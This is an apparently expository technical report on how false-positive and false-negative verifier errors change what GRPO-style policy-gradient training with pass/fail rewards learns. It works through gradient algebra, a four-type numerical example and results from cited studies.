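# How reward errors change what policy-gradient training learns when rewards are pass or fail

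## Binary rewards, policy gradients and two kinds of checking error

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) further trains a language model that has already learned from text. The model writes several responses to a problem, a checking program passes or fails each one, and a parameter update makes the passed responses more likely and the failed ones less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its spread to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

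In mathematics, the checker usually extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. If the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a checker that compares strings fails a correct answer. In coding, the checker runs the model's program against unit tests, which compare its output with the expected output on a few chosen inputs. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and every test list contains a positive number. A program that starts its running maximum at zero passes all the tests, but it returns 0 for a list containing only −3 and −5.

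### Rewards and error rates

The model in training is the policy, written π(y|x): the probability of each response y to a prompt x. The checker is the verifier. Two rewards need separate names. The clean reward R* is 1 if the response really is correct and 0 otherwise, and nobody observes it during training. The observed reward R is the verdict that the verifier gives, also 1 or 0. Two rates connect them:

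a = P(R = 1 | R* = 0), the false-positive rate: how often a wrong response passes.

b = P(R = 0 | R* = 1), the false-negative rate: how often a correct response fails.

Correct responses pass at rate 1 − b and wrong ones at rate a. The difference between these rates is Youden's index, J = 1 − a − b. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information about correctness, and negative when wrong responses pass more often than correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50.

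These error rates are averages over many responses. The acceptance probability m(x,y) describes a single response. It is the probability, over any randomness in the verifier, that the verifier accepts response y to prompt x. For a fixed string comparison, m is always 0 or 1, while a language-model judge that samples its verdict can also give values in between.

### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the average observed reward. For one prompt that objective is

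V = Σ_y π(y|x) m(x,y).

The verifier stays fixed while the policy's parameters move, so the gradient acts only on π. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, it follows that

∇V = Σ_y m(x,y) ∇π(y|x) = E[ m(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) ] = E[ R ∇log π(y|x) ].

The last step holds because the mean of R given the response is m. The vector ∇log π(y|x), called the score function, points in the direction that makes response y more likely. We can estimate the gradient by sampling many responses, multiplying the score function of each by its verdict, and averaging the results. This estimator is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and the methods in use today are variations on it.

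Everything later rests on one property of the score function, which is that it averages to zero under the policy:

E[ ∇log π(y|x) ] = Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their changes cancel and E[∇log π] = 0. Adding a constant c to every reward therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, because E[(R + c) ∇log π] = E[R ∇log π] + c · 0. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, but it must not depend on which response the policy sampled. If a verifier passes 30% of responses regardless of content, the expected gradient is zero. In general, the gradient is the covariance between the acceptance probability m and the score function ∇log π, so only differences in m between responses to the same prompt can change the policy on average.

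The constant cancels in expectation, but it still affects the update computed from a finite sample. With 0/1 rewards, plain REINFORCE computes its update only from accepted responses, because rejected ones have weight zero. Subtracting a constant c gives each accepted response weight 1 − c and each rejected one weight −c, so rejected responses also contribute to the update. The subtracted quantity is called a baseline and is usually used to reduce the randomness of the estimate. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) set out the common choices side by side. The weights below apply their formulas to a group of eight responses to one prompt, two of them accepted.

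| Method | Accepted response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| Group mean subtracted (Dr. GRPO) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group mean subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the other seven. That mean is independent of the response being compared, so using it does not change the expected gradient. Dr. GRPO uses the mean of all eight, which includes the response's own reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that this shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of 1 − 1/K for a group of K responses. With eight responses the factor is 7/8, and the gradient's direction does not change.

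The last row is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek-R1 used and the one behind most of the experiments on faulty verifiers. Its weight for response i, called the advantage, is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This is group normalisation. A constant added to every reward in the group now drops out exactly, in each sample as well as on average. If all eight responses receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

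Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all the weights in a group by the same positive number, so it changes the length of the group's step but not its direction. It also changes how much each prompt counts relative to others. Heckel and colleagues show that mean subtraction alone weights a prompt by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of accepted responses, whereas GRPO weights it by the square root of that. A prompt with one acceptance in eight therefore counts 44% as much as an evenly split prompt under mean subtraction, and 66% as much under GRPO.

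Full GRPO also includes clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the probability of a token, and a KL penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Cai and colleagues restrict their exact guarantee to the subtraction of the mean, and treat the update under small steps as only approximately a REINFORCE step. The same limit applies to the algebra for each kind of error.

### Errors that ignore the response and errors that depend on it

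Suppose an audit finds that a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses. Two different kinds of verifier could produce this result. The first accepts each wrong response with probability 0.1, regardless of its content. The second accepts every wrong response that opens with a certain phrase and rejects all other wrong responses, and a tenth of wrong responses currently open with that phrase.

For the first verifier, m is 1 − b for every correct response and a for every wrong one. Statisticians call this class-conditional noise, because the probability of passing depends only on whether the response is correct. For the second verifier, m varies among wrong responses, so the error is response-dependent, and the opening phrase is its trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) makes the same distinction between random label flips and systematic errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid.

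In the algebra the difference is one covariance. Among responses of equal correctness,

E[ R ∇log π | R* ] = E[ R | R* ] · E[ ∇log π | R* ] + Cov( R, ∇log π | R* ).

With class-conditional noise, the last term is zero and the gradient is the clean gradient multiplied by J. With response-dependent error, the last term is generally nonzero and pushes the policy towards or away from the trigger.

The second verifier's error rate, a, also depends on the policy. It is 10% only while a tenth of wrong responses contain the phrase. If training raised that share to a half, a would rise to 50%, even with the verifier unchanged. An audit of saved responses measures a and b for the policy that wrote them, and both rates may be different a few hundred steps later.

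A deterministic verifier, such as a string comparison, gives the same response the same verdict every time, so strictly speaking all of its errors depend on the response rather than being random. In practice, their effect on training depends on whether the misjudged responses share a property that the policy can produce more or less often. If the errors are scattered over millions of possible responses with no common feature, the policy has little pattern to learn, and its updates are close to those under random errors with the same average rates.

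### One prompt, four types of response

This report compares the cases using a small numerical example. The example and all results calculated from it are the report's own, not published findings. Responses to a single prompt fall into four types, depending on whether they are correct and whether they have some feature, such as a decimal answer, a stock opening phrase or a switch of language. At the start, 20% of responses are correct. The feature appears in 10% of both correct and wrong responses, so it initially has no correlation with correctness.

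An earlier paper, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), also groups responses in this way. It treats a language model's responses to one prompt as a handful of recurring solution modes, some correct and some wrong, and follows the probability of each through training.

The growth rule is that each type's probability is proportional to its starting value times exp(m t), where m is the type's acceptance probability and t is training time:

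p_i(t) = p_i(0) exp(m_i t) / Σ_j p_j(0) exp(m_j t).

Differentiation gives dp_i/dt = p_i (m_i − m̄), where m̄ is the average acceptance probability under the current policy. This is the replicator equation from biology. Types that pass more often than average become more common, and those that pass less often become rarer. Adding a constant to every m multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so it changes nothing, consistent with the zero-mean property above. A type that starts at zero probability stays there, so the example covers only behaviour that the policy already shows occasionally.

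With clean rewards, m is 1 for both correct types and 0 for both wrong types. The ratio of correct to wrong responses starts at 0.2/0.8 and grows as exp(t), so accuracy passes 50% when exp(t) = 4, at t = 1.39.

| Type | Start | t = 1.39 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.751 |
| Correct, with the feature | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.149 |
| Wrong, with the feature | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
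| Accuracy | 20% | 50% | 83% |

With clean rewards, the feature's share stays at 10% throughout because those rewards neither favor nor penalize its use. Any change in that share under a faulty verifier therefore comes from the verifier's errors.

The rule is an idealisation that describes the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the response distribution changes, whereas an ordinary gradient uses the change in the parameters. Rad and colleagues derive the discrete form by choosing the new distribution that maximises expected advantage minus a KL penalty for moving away from the old one. This multiplies each probability by the exponential of its advantage times the step size. In a large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation only makes the policy move faster along the same path. The standard deviation is 0.4 at the start of the example, so the policy initially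 moves 2.5 times as fast.

An ordinary gradient on a softmax policy, whose probabilities are normalised exponentials of adjustable scores called logits, has an extra factor that favours types that are already common. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show that for a mixture of fixed behaviours, the logit of behaviour i moves at rate p_i (m_i − m̄), in the notation used here. The extra factor is p_i. They prove that when two behaviours tie for the best reward, the ratio of the more common one to the other keeps growing. In the four-type example with clean rewards, the logit for correct plain responses initially rises at a rate of 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144, and the logit for correct responses with the feature at only 0.016. At the same learning rate, accuracy now reaches 50% at about t = 4.0, and by then correct plain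 responses outnumber correct featured ones by 18.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found that the same factor slows learning in repeated games. Their softmax learner faced an opponent who played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switched, the learner rarely played tails, and this low probability slowed its recovery. Hedge, an algorithm that multiplies probabilities by exponentials as the growth rule does, adapted much faster.

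This matters whenever a verifier favours something the policy rarely does. Under the growth rule, a rare type multiplies at full speed from the first step, whereas an ordinary gradient slows its growth until it is common. The times computed for rare features are therefore best treated as too early, and the predicted direction of change is more reliable than the timing.

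## Correct answers rejected at random

The simplest faulty verifier never accepts a wrong response and rejects each correct one with the same probability b. This is roughly what happens when a busy server drops submitted programs at random and the verifier counts each dropped program as a failure. These errors make training slower and noisier but don't change the best policy.

### Why the gradient shrinks by 1 − b

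For one prompt, the clean gradient is E[R* ∇log π(y|x)], and training follows E[R ∇log π(y|x)] instead. Four steps connect them.

Average first over the verifier's randomness, holding the response fixed. The score function depends only on the response, so it comes out of the inner average:

E[ R ∇log π(y|x) ] = E[ E[R | y] ∇log π(y|x) ].

Now assume that the flip is independent of the response given correctness. Once it is settled whether y is correct, nothing else about y affects its chance of rejection, so E[R | y] can be replaced by E[R | R*]:

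= E[ E[R | R*] ∇log π(y|x) ].

Wrong responses never pass, so E[R | R* = 0] = 0. Correct ones pass at rate 1 − b, so E[R | R* = 1] = 1 − b. The single expression (1 − b)R* covers both cases:

= E[ (1 − b) R* ∇log π(y|x) ].

Finally, b is a constant, so it comes out of the average:

= (1 − b) E[ R* ∇log π(y|x) ].

Cai and colleagues make the same two assumptions, constant rates and independence given correctness, and prove a result that also allows false positives. Setting their false-positive rate to zero gives the factor 1 − b.

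If independence fails, the covariance term from the previous section is no longer zero, and the direction of the gradient can change. Suppose the busy server drops slow programs more often than fast ones. Slow correct programs then pass less often than fast correct ones, so training favours the fast ones.

If b changes during training but is the same for every prompt at any given moment, the gradient keeps its direction and only the speed of learning varies. If b differs between prompts, each prompt's gradient is multiplied by its own 1 − b. With b = 0.1 on problems with whole-number answers and b = 0.5 on problems with fractions, the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, so the whole-number problems count 1.8 times as much, relative to the fraction problems, as they would under clean rewards. Because all prompts share the model's parameters, this can change the direction of the combined gradient. A policy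 that answers every prompt correctly still has the highest possible expected reward.

The objective shrinks by the same factor as the gradient. Averaging (1 − b)R* over responses gives V = (1 − b)V*, where V* is the average clean reward. If b is below 1, this factor is positive, so any policy that maximizes V* also maximizes V.

### The example with b = 0.4

In the four-type example, both correct types now pass with probability 0.6 instead of 1, and the two wrong types still never pass. The initial average acceptance probability m̄ falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The table gives the gradient component p_i(m_i − m̄) for each type.

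| Type | Start | Clean gradient | Gradient with b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.18 | 0.1440 | 0.0864 |
| Correct, with the feature | 0.02 | 0.0160 | 0.0096 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.72 | −0.1440 | −0.0864 |
| Wrong, with the feature | 0.08 | −0.0160 | −0.0096 |

Every component is 0.6 times its clean value, so the ratio of correct to wrong responses grows as exp(0.6t) instead of exp(t). Accuracy passes 50% at t = 2.31, when exp(0.6t) = 4, instead of at t = 1.39.

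| Training time | Accuracy, clean rewards | Accuracy, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.39 | 50% | 36% |
| 2.31 | 72% | 50% |
| 3 | 83% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.0% |

The noisy run passes through the same policies as the clean one but takes 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as long to reach each, a pattern Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". The feature's share stays at 10% because both correct types lose the same fraction of their reward. Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits slows by the same factor, reaching 50% accuracy at about t = 6.7 instead of 4.0.

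The observed reward understates the policy's accuracy in this run. It starts at 12% and levels off near 60% because the verifier keeps rejecting four in ten correct answers. Someone watching only the reward curve might conclude that the policy had stopped improving at 60% accuracy, when nearly all its answers were correct.

### What "slower" means in practice

Plain gradient ascent adds the gradient times a learning rate η to the parameters. If the gradient is 0.6 times its clean value, dividing η by 0.6 restores the average update exactly. Cai and colleagues note that the learning rate can absorb a positive scale factor.

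Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step size automatically. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average u of recent gradients and a running average w of their squares. Leaving out some smaller corrections, its step is

η u / (√w + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. Multiply every gradient by 0.6, and u is multiplied by 0.6, w by 0.36 and √w by 0.6. Apart from ε, the factor cancels, and Adam takes the same step as before without any change to η.

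Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Adam?* that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can match AdamW in RLVR, though it needed a much larger learning rate. On Qwen3-8B, with responses limited to about 3,000 tokens, SGD averaged 55.8% over six benchmarks and AdamW 55.6%. The choice of optimiser matters when a verifier rejects correct answers, because a learning rate tuned for SGD on a clean verifier would be too small by a factor of 1/(1 − b) on this noisy one, whereas AdamW would make most of that adjustment automatically.

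Neither adjustment removes the randomness that the rejections add. The factor 0.6 applies to the average gradient, but each update uses a finite sample of responses, and the sampling noise in that update shrinks less than the average does.

At 20% accuracy, rejecting correct answers at random with probability b = 0.4 means that each update needs roughly 1.8 times as many responses to be equally reliable. The score function of a long response sums contributions from hundreds of tokens, most of which have little to do with whether the answer is correct. Once the mean reward has been subtracted, the variance of the gradient estimate is therefore roughly proportional to the variance of the reward. A 0/1 reward with pass rate q has variance q(1 − q). The rejections lower the pass rate from 0.20 to 0.12, which reduces the variance from 0.160 to 0.106, or 66% of its original value. The squared length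 of the average gradient falls to 0.6² = 36%, so the ratio of noise to signal is 0.66/0.36 ≈ 1.8 times as high.

| Accuracy | Reward variance, clean | Reward variance, b = 0.4 | Responses needed, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.106 | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.210 | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.248 | 7.7 times |

The harm from these rejections grows with accuracy because clean rewards become nearly constant when almost every answer is correct, while the noisy verifier still rejects 40% of those correct answers. Rad and colleagues find a related effect for GRPO. In their model, accuracy approaches 100% with or without false negatives, but the share of wrong responses eventually falls as 1/t² without them and as 1/t with them. Late in training, halving the remaining errors therefore requires 1.4 times the total training time without false negatives and twice the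 total training time with them.

This noise also limits what Adam can cancel. When noise dominates the gradient, √w mostly reflects the noise, so Adam's average progress per step depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. On the rough figures above, that progress is 74% of its clean value at 20% accuracy and 36% at 90%. With plain SGD, multiplying η by 1.67 restores the average step but also amplifies the noise. At 20% accuracy, this makes the random part of each update about 35% larger than in the clean run.

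Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Adam's running average of past gradients and the next gradient. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, meaning the two pointed in almost the same direction, and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, meaning they were essentially unrelated. They attribute the low similarity to the objective shifting as the policy changes. Gradients made up mostly of sampling noise would also give a value near zero, and the measurement does not distinguish between the two explanations.

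In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) study the same ratio, defined as the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. They calculate it exactly for several control problems and find that it typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum. Ascent on the exact gradient could continue towards a nearly deterministic policy, but updates from samples often failed to converge. The problems use Gaussian policies and have no verifier errors, so the numbers do not carry over to language models. The results still show that training with a fixed step size can fail to reach the optimum even when the gradient estimate is correct on average.

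### Groups with no accepted response

With GRPO and related methods, some of this harm comes from groups in which every response gets the same verdict, because the prompt then adds nothing to the update. Random rejections make such groups more common on hard prompts, where a group may contain only a few correct responses and all of them can be rejected.

If a policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, the chance that none of eight responses passes under clean rewards is 0.8⁸ = 16.8%. If 40% of correct answers are rejected at random (b = 0.4), each response passes with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the chance that none passes rises to 0.88⁸ = 36.0%. In a batch of 64 such prompts, about 53 contribute to the update under clean rewards, compared with about 41 under noisy rewards.

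| Accuracy on the prompt | Groups with no gradient, clean | Groups with no gradient, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 78% |
| 20% | 17% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.9% |

The factor 1 − b already accounts for these silent groups, since the average gradient includes their zeros. Part of the loss comes from these groups, and it falls unevenly because the model learns nothing from any of the eight responses it generates in each one. Larger groups help on hard prompts because more attempts make it more likely that at least one correct response passes.

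At 90% accuracy the effect reverses. Under clean rewards, 43% of groups are silent because all eight responses are correct. With b = 0.4, about 98% of those groups receive mixed rewards. GRPO then makes the responses that the verifier happened to reject less likely and the others more likely, although all of them are correct. These changes cancel on average, but they add noise to the update. A low count of silent groups therefore doesn't show that the verifier is working well.

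### Training on decimal sums

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tests random false negatives on arithmetic problems whose answers a program can compute exactly. The problems are sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and come from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates reasoning problems automatically. The model works through each sum and puts its final answer in a box, and the checker compares that answer with the true one. The researchers corrupt the checker's verdict in a controlled way and record both the corrupted and clean rewards.

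The experiments train two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on problems whose difficulty is set so that both models start at about 20% accuracy and reach about 90% with clean rewards. Each run uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps. Each step uses 64 new problems with four responses each, so the model sees 32,000 different problems once each. The optimiser is AdaFactor, which uses less memory than Adam but, like Adam, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. A constant rescaling of the gradient should therefore largely cancel in these runs too.

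For random false negatives, the verifier rejects each correct answer with probability b, set to 0.2 or 0.5. Four responses per problem is a small group for this much noise. If every problem started at 20% accuracy, the share of groups with no accepted response would be 41% with clean rewards, 50% with b = 0.2 and 66% with b = 0.5. All three shares are higher in practice because problems vary in difficulty.

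After training, the researchers test each model on 500 new problems, with 16 responses to each. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Before training | Clean rewards | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 20.6 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 84.1 |
| OLMo3-7B | 16.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 80.0 |

Qwen behaves as the algebra predicts, finishing only 1.5 points below its clean run even when the verifier rejects half of its correct answers. OLMo finishes 4.3 points below its clean run with b = 0.2 and 13.5 points below with b = 0.5. According to the caption to the paper's main training curves, random noise delays training but both models reach "similar final performance". The test scores support that description for Qwen but not for OLMo with b = 0.5.

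Even when a problem counts as solved if any of the 16 responses is correct, OLMo solves fewer problems after training with b = 0.5 (87.0%) than after clean training (96.2%). The noisy run therefore left more problems entirely unsolved, and it also made the model less consistent on those it could solve.

The proof covers the direction of the average gradient and the location of the optimum, but not how far a run gets in a fixed number of steps, so a lower score after 500 steps does not contradict it. Under the growth rule, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers rises at a constant rate. If OLMo had followed that rule from 16.2% to 93.5% in the clean run, a run at half the speed would have ended at about 63%. OLMo's noisy run reached 80.0%, well above that, so slower learning alone could account for the whole gap. Qwen may have come close to its ceiling early enough for its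 noisy run to catch up.

The paper's larger experiment, with OLMo3-32B, is consistent with this. The gap between clean and delayed runs was wider, which the researchers attribute to stopping after 250 steps instead of 500. An unfinished run is hard to recognise because the cosine schedule lowers the learning rate towards zero by the last step. Accuracy can then level off because the updates have become tiny, even if the policy could still improve.

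Still, the OLMo result does not establish that the 13.5-point gap comes only from slower learning. The paper describes repeating runs with three random seeds for clean training and response-dependent false positives, but not for random false negatives, so the 80.0% may come from a single run. Noise could also have moved the policy to a point from which it recovers slowly or not at all. Training OLMo for longer at b = 0.5, with the learning-rate schedule stretched to match, would help distinguish these explanations, because the gap should close if noise only slows learning.

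## Random errors in both directions at unequal rates

A verifier that rejects some correct answers at random may also accept some wrong ones, usually at a different rate. Suppose every wrong response passes with probability a and every correct one fails with probability b, whatever else the response contains. The average gradient is then the clean gradient multiplied by Youden's index, J = 1 − a − b. It keeps its direction if J is positive, is zero if J is zero, and reverses if J is negative. Two verifiers with the same J can slow GRPO by very different amounts, depending on which error is more common and how hard the prompt is.

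### Why the false-positive rate cancels

Given whether a response is correct, its expected observed reward has only two possible values: a for a wrong response and 1 − b for a correct one. One expression covers both:

E[ R | R* ] = a + (1 − a − b) R* = a + J R*.

This is the affine identity, "affine" meaning a constant plus a multiple. Substituting it into the policy gradient, under the same independence assumption as for pure false negatives, gives

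E[ R ∇log π ] = a E[ ∇log π ] + J E[ R* ∇log π ] = J E[ R* ∇log π ].

The term with a disappears because the score function averages to zero. Setting a = 0 recovers the factor 1 − b for random rejections. The objective becomes V = a + J V*, so a positive J again leaves the best policy unchanged.

When J is not negative, the identity can be pictured as a mix of random and correct verdicts. A verifier with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 behaves like one that passes a random 10% of responses regardless of correctness, fails another random 20%, and judges the remaining 70% correctly. Correct responses then pass at a rate of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and wrong ones at 0.1, which match 1 − b and a. Only the verdicts on the 70% carry information about correctness, and J is that share.

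As with random rejections, the cancellation holds only on average. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one by chance, GRPO makes that response more likely, which adds noise to the update.

### The sign of J

In the four-type example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both correct types pass with probability 0.8 and both wrong types with probability 0.1. The average acceptance probability starts at 0.24. The gradient component for correct plain responses is 0.18 × (0.80 − 0.24) = 0.1008, which is 0.7 times its clean value of 0.1440, and the other three components shrink by the same factor. The ratio of correct to wrong responses therefore grows as exp(0.7t), and accuracy reaches 50% at t = 1.98, instead of 1.39 with clean rewards.

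The table compares this run with runs whose verifiers have J = 0 (a = b = 0.5) and J = −0.1 (a = 0.6, b = 0.5).

| Training time | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0 | J = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.39 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| 1.98 | 64% | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 97% | 89% | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.6% | 20% | 8% |

Accuracy rises to 100% when J = 0.7 and falls slowly towards zero when J = −0.1. The feature's share again stays at 10% in every column.

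The observed reward V can rise even while accuracy falls. At J = 0.7, V rises from 24% to 80%, and anyone who knows the two error rates can recover the accuracy as (V − a)/J. At J = −0.1, wrong answers earn slightly more on average than correct ones, so training raises V from 58% to 60% while accuracy falls to zero.

A verifier's overall accuracy does not determine J. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly 5% of the time, a verifier that rejects everything is right 95% of the time, but its J is 0 and the policy learns nothing. J also has to be positive on each kind of prompt, because the average over the whole dataset can be positive even if the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones on part of it.

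### Equal J, unequal cost

With mean subtraction alone, as in Dr. GRPO, two verifiers with J = 0.6 give the same average gradient. Gupta and Joshi point out that the scaling by J is exact in that case, while GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive it. Let p be the policy's accuracy on a prompt and q = a + Jp the share of its responses that the verifier accepts. In a large group, clean GRPO divides by √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the clean reward. With the faulty verifier it divides by √(q(1 − q)) instead. The gradient for that prompt is therefore the clean one multiplied by

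κ = J √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ).

This factor is also the correlation between the observed and the clean reward. Their covariance is E[R R*] − qp = p(1 − b) − p(a + Jp) = J p(1 − p), and dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations gives κ. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so random errors never strengthen GRPO's average gradient on a prompt.

κ also measures the damage from sampling noise, with or without the division. If the variance of the gradient estimate is roughly proportional to the variance of the reward, as assumed in the false-negative case, an equally reliable update needs 1/κ² times as many responses. The table compares b = 0.4 with a = 0.4, with the other rate at zero in each case, so J is 0.6 throughout.

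| Accuracy p | κ, false negatives only | κ, false positives only | Responses needed, false negatives | Responses needed, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.12 | 1.7 times | 68 times |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 1.7 times | 7.7 times |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.76 | 7.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 99% | 0.12 | 0.77 | 68 times | 1.7 times |

False positives do the most harm on hard prompts because wrong responses are plentiful there. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time and we sample 100 responses. If the verifier's only errors are false negatives at a 40% rate, it accepts about 6 responses, all of them correct. If its only errors are false positives at the same rate, it accepts all 10 correct responses and 36 wrong ones, so fewer than a quarter of the responses that training reinforces are correct. At 90% accuracy, false negatives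 do more harm, because the verifier rejects 36 correct responses along with the 10 wrong ones. The two errors always do equal harm at 50% accuracy.

False positives also make a hard prompt look like one of medium difficulty. A prompt with 1% accuracy appears to have a pass rate of 40.6%, so GRPO divides by a standard deviation of 0.49 instead of 0.10 and loses the amplification it normally gives to rare successes. Methods designed to favour hard prompts have the same problem. One weighting that Heckel and colleagues propose divides a prompt's centred rewards by its pass rate, so the multiplier for this prompt would be about 2.5 instead of 100.

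Changing the learning rate cannot correct for κ, because κ differs between prompts. Clean GRPO gives equal weight to a prompt at 10% accuracy and one at 90%. With a = 0.4 and no false negatives, the easier prompt gets 2.1 times the weight of the harder one. The reverse holds with b = 0.4 and no false positives.

These figures assume large groups, and the difference is smaller in small groups. In any group of eight with mixed verdicts, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, which limits how much GRPO can amplify a rare success. Averaging over groups of eight at 10% accuracy gives factors of 0.63 for false negatives and 0.48 for false positives, compared with 0.76 and 0.36 for large groups. The noise is still much worse with false positives.

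### How the cost changes as a prompt is learned

As a policy improves on a prompt, it passes through both halves of the table. Under the growth rule with large-group GRPO normalisation, accuracy changes at the rate J p(1 − p)/√(q(1 − q)). Integrating this equation gives the time each stage of learning takes. Both faulty verifiers again have J = 0.6.

| Stage | Clean | False negatives only | False positives only |
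|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | 0.73 | 0.96 | 2.65 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.93 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.44 | 1.97 | 0.58 |
| Whole path | 2.74 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

The whole path takes equally long with either error, but false positives make the first stage 3.6 times as long as with clean rewards, while false negatives make the last stage 4.5 times as long. In a training run that stops early, false positives will therefore look worse if most prompts are still hard, and false negatives will look worse if most are nearly mastered.

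The table below shows how much this can matter at measured error rates. Its first two rows use the MATH-500 rates given earlier for a rule-based checker and a language-model verifier. The other rows use rates that El Mansouri and colleagues estimated for three reward models (models trained to score responses) after converting the models' scores to pass or fail.

| Verifier | a | b | J | κ at 10% accuracy | κ at 90% accuracy |
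|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0 | 0.104 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Language-model verifier | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, on code | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

AceMath-7B-RM and the language-model verifier have similar values of J, 0.59 and 0.50. But on prompts at 10% accuracy, AceMath-7B-RM keeps about twice as much of the clean signal, because it accepts only 2% of wrong answers. These values of κ assume that all errors are random, which is doubtful for verifiers that are themselves models. El Mansouri and colleagues also made their wrong answers by altering numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs, and a policy's own mistakes may be easier or harder to detect.

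### The mean-field model

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., January 2026) presents the fullest theory of random errors in GRPO. The theory is a mean-field model, which replaces each random update with its average and follows the resulting smooth curve. The simplest version has one prompt and two kinds of response, correct and wrong.

The derivation starts from GRPO's advantage. With σ = √(q(1 − q)), a correct response has an average advantage of (1 − b − q)/σ and a wrong one has (a − q)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ. To turn this gap into a change in accuracy, Rad and colleagues multiply by p(1 − p) twice. The first factor comes from the gradient with respect to the logit that controls the policy, and the second from converting a change in the logit into a change in probability. The result is

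dp/dt = η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J alone decides the direction:

- If J > 0, accuracy rises towards 100%.
- If J = 0, the average update is zero.
- If J < 0, accuracy falls towards zero.

Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition, because a small change in the error rates that moves J across zero reverses the long-run outcome. In a real run at J = 0, the policy wanders randomly because each group is a finite sample, much as gene frequencies drift in a small population. The typical size of these movements is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

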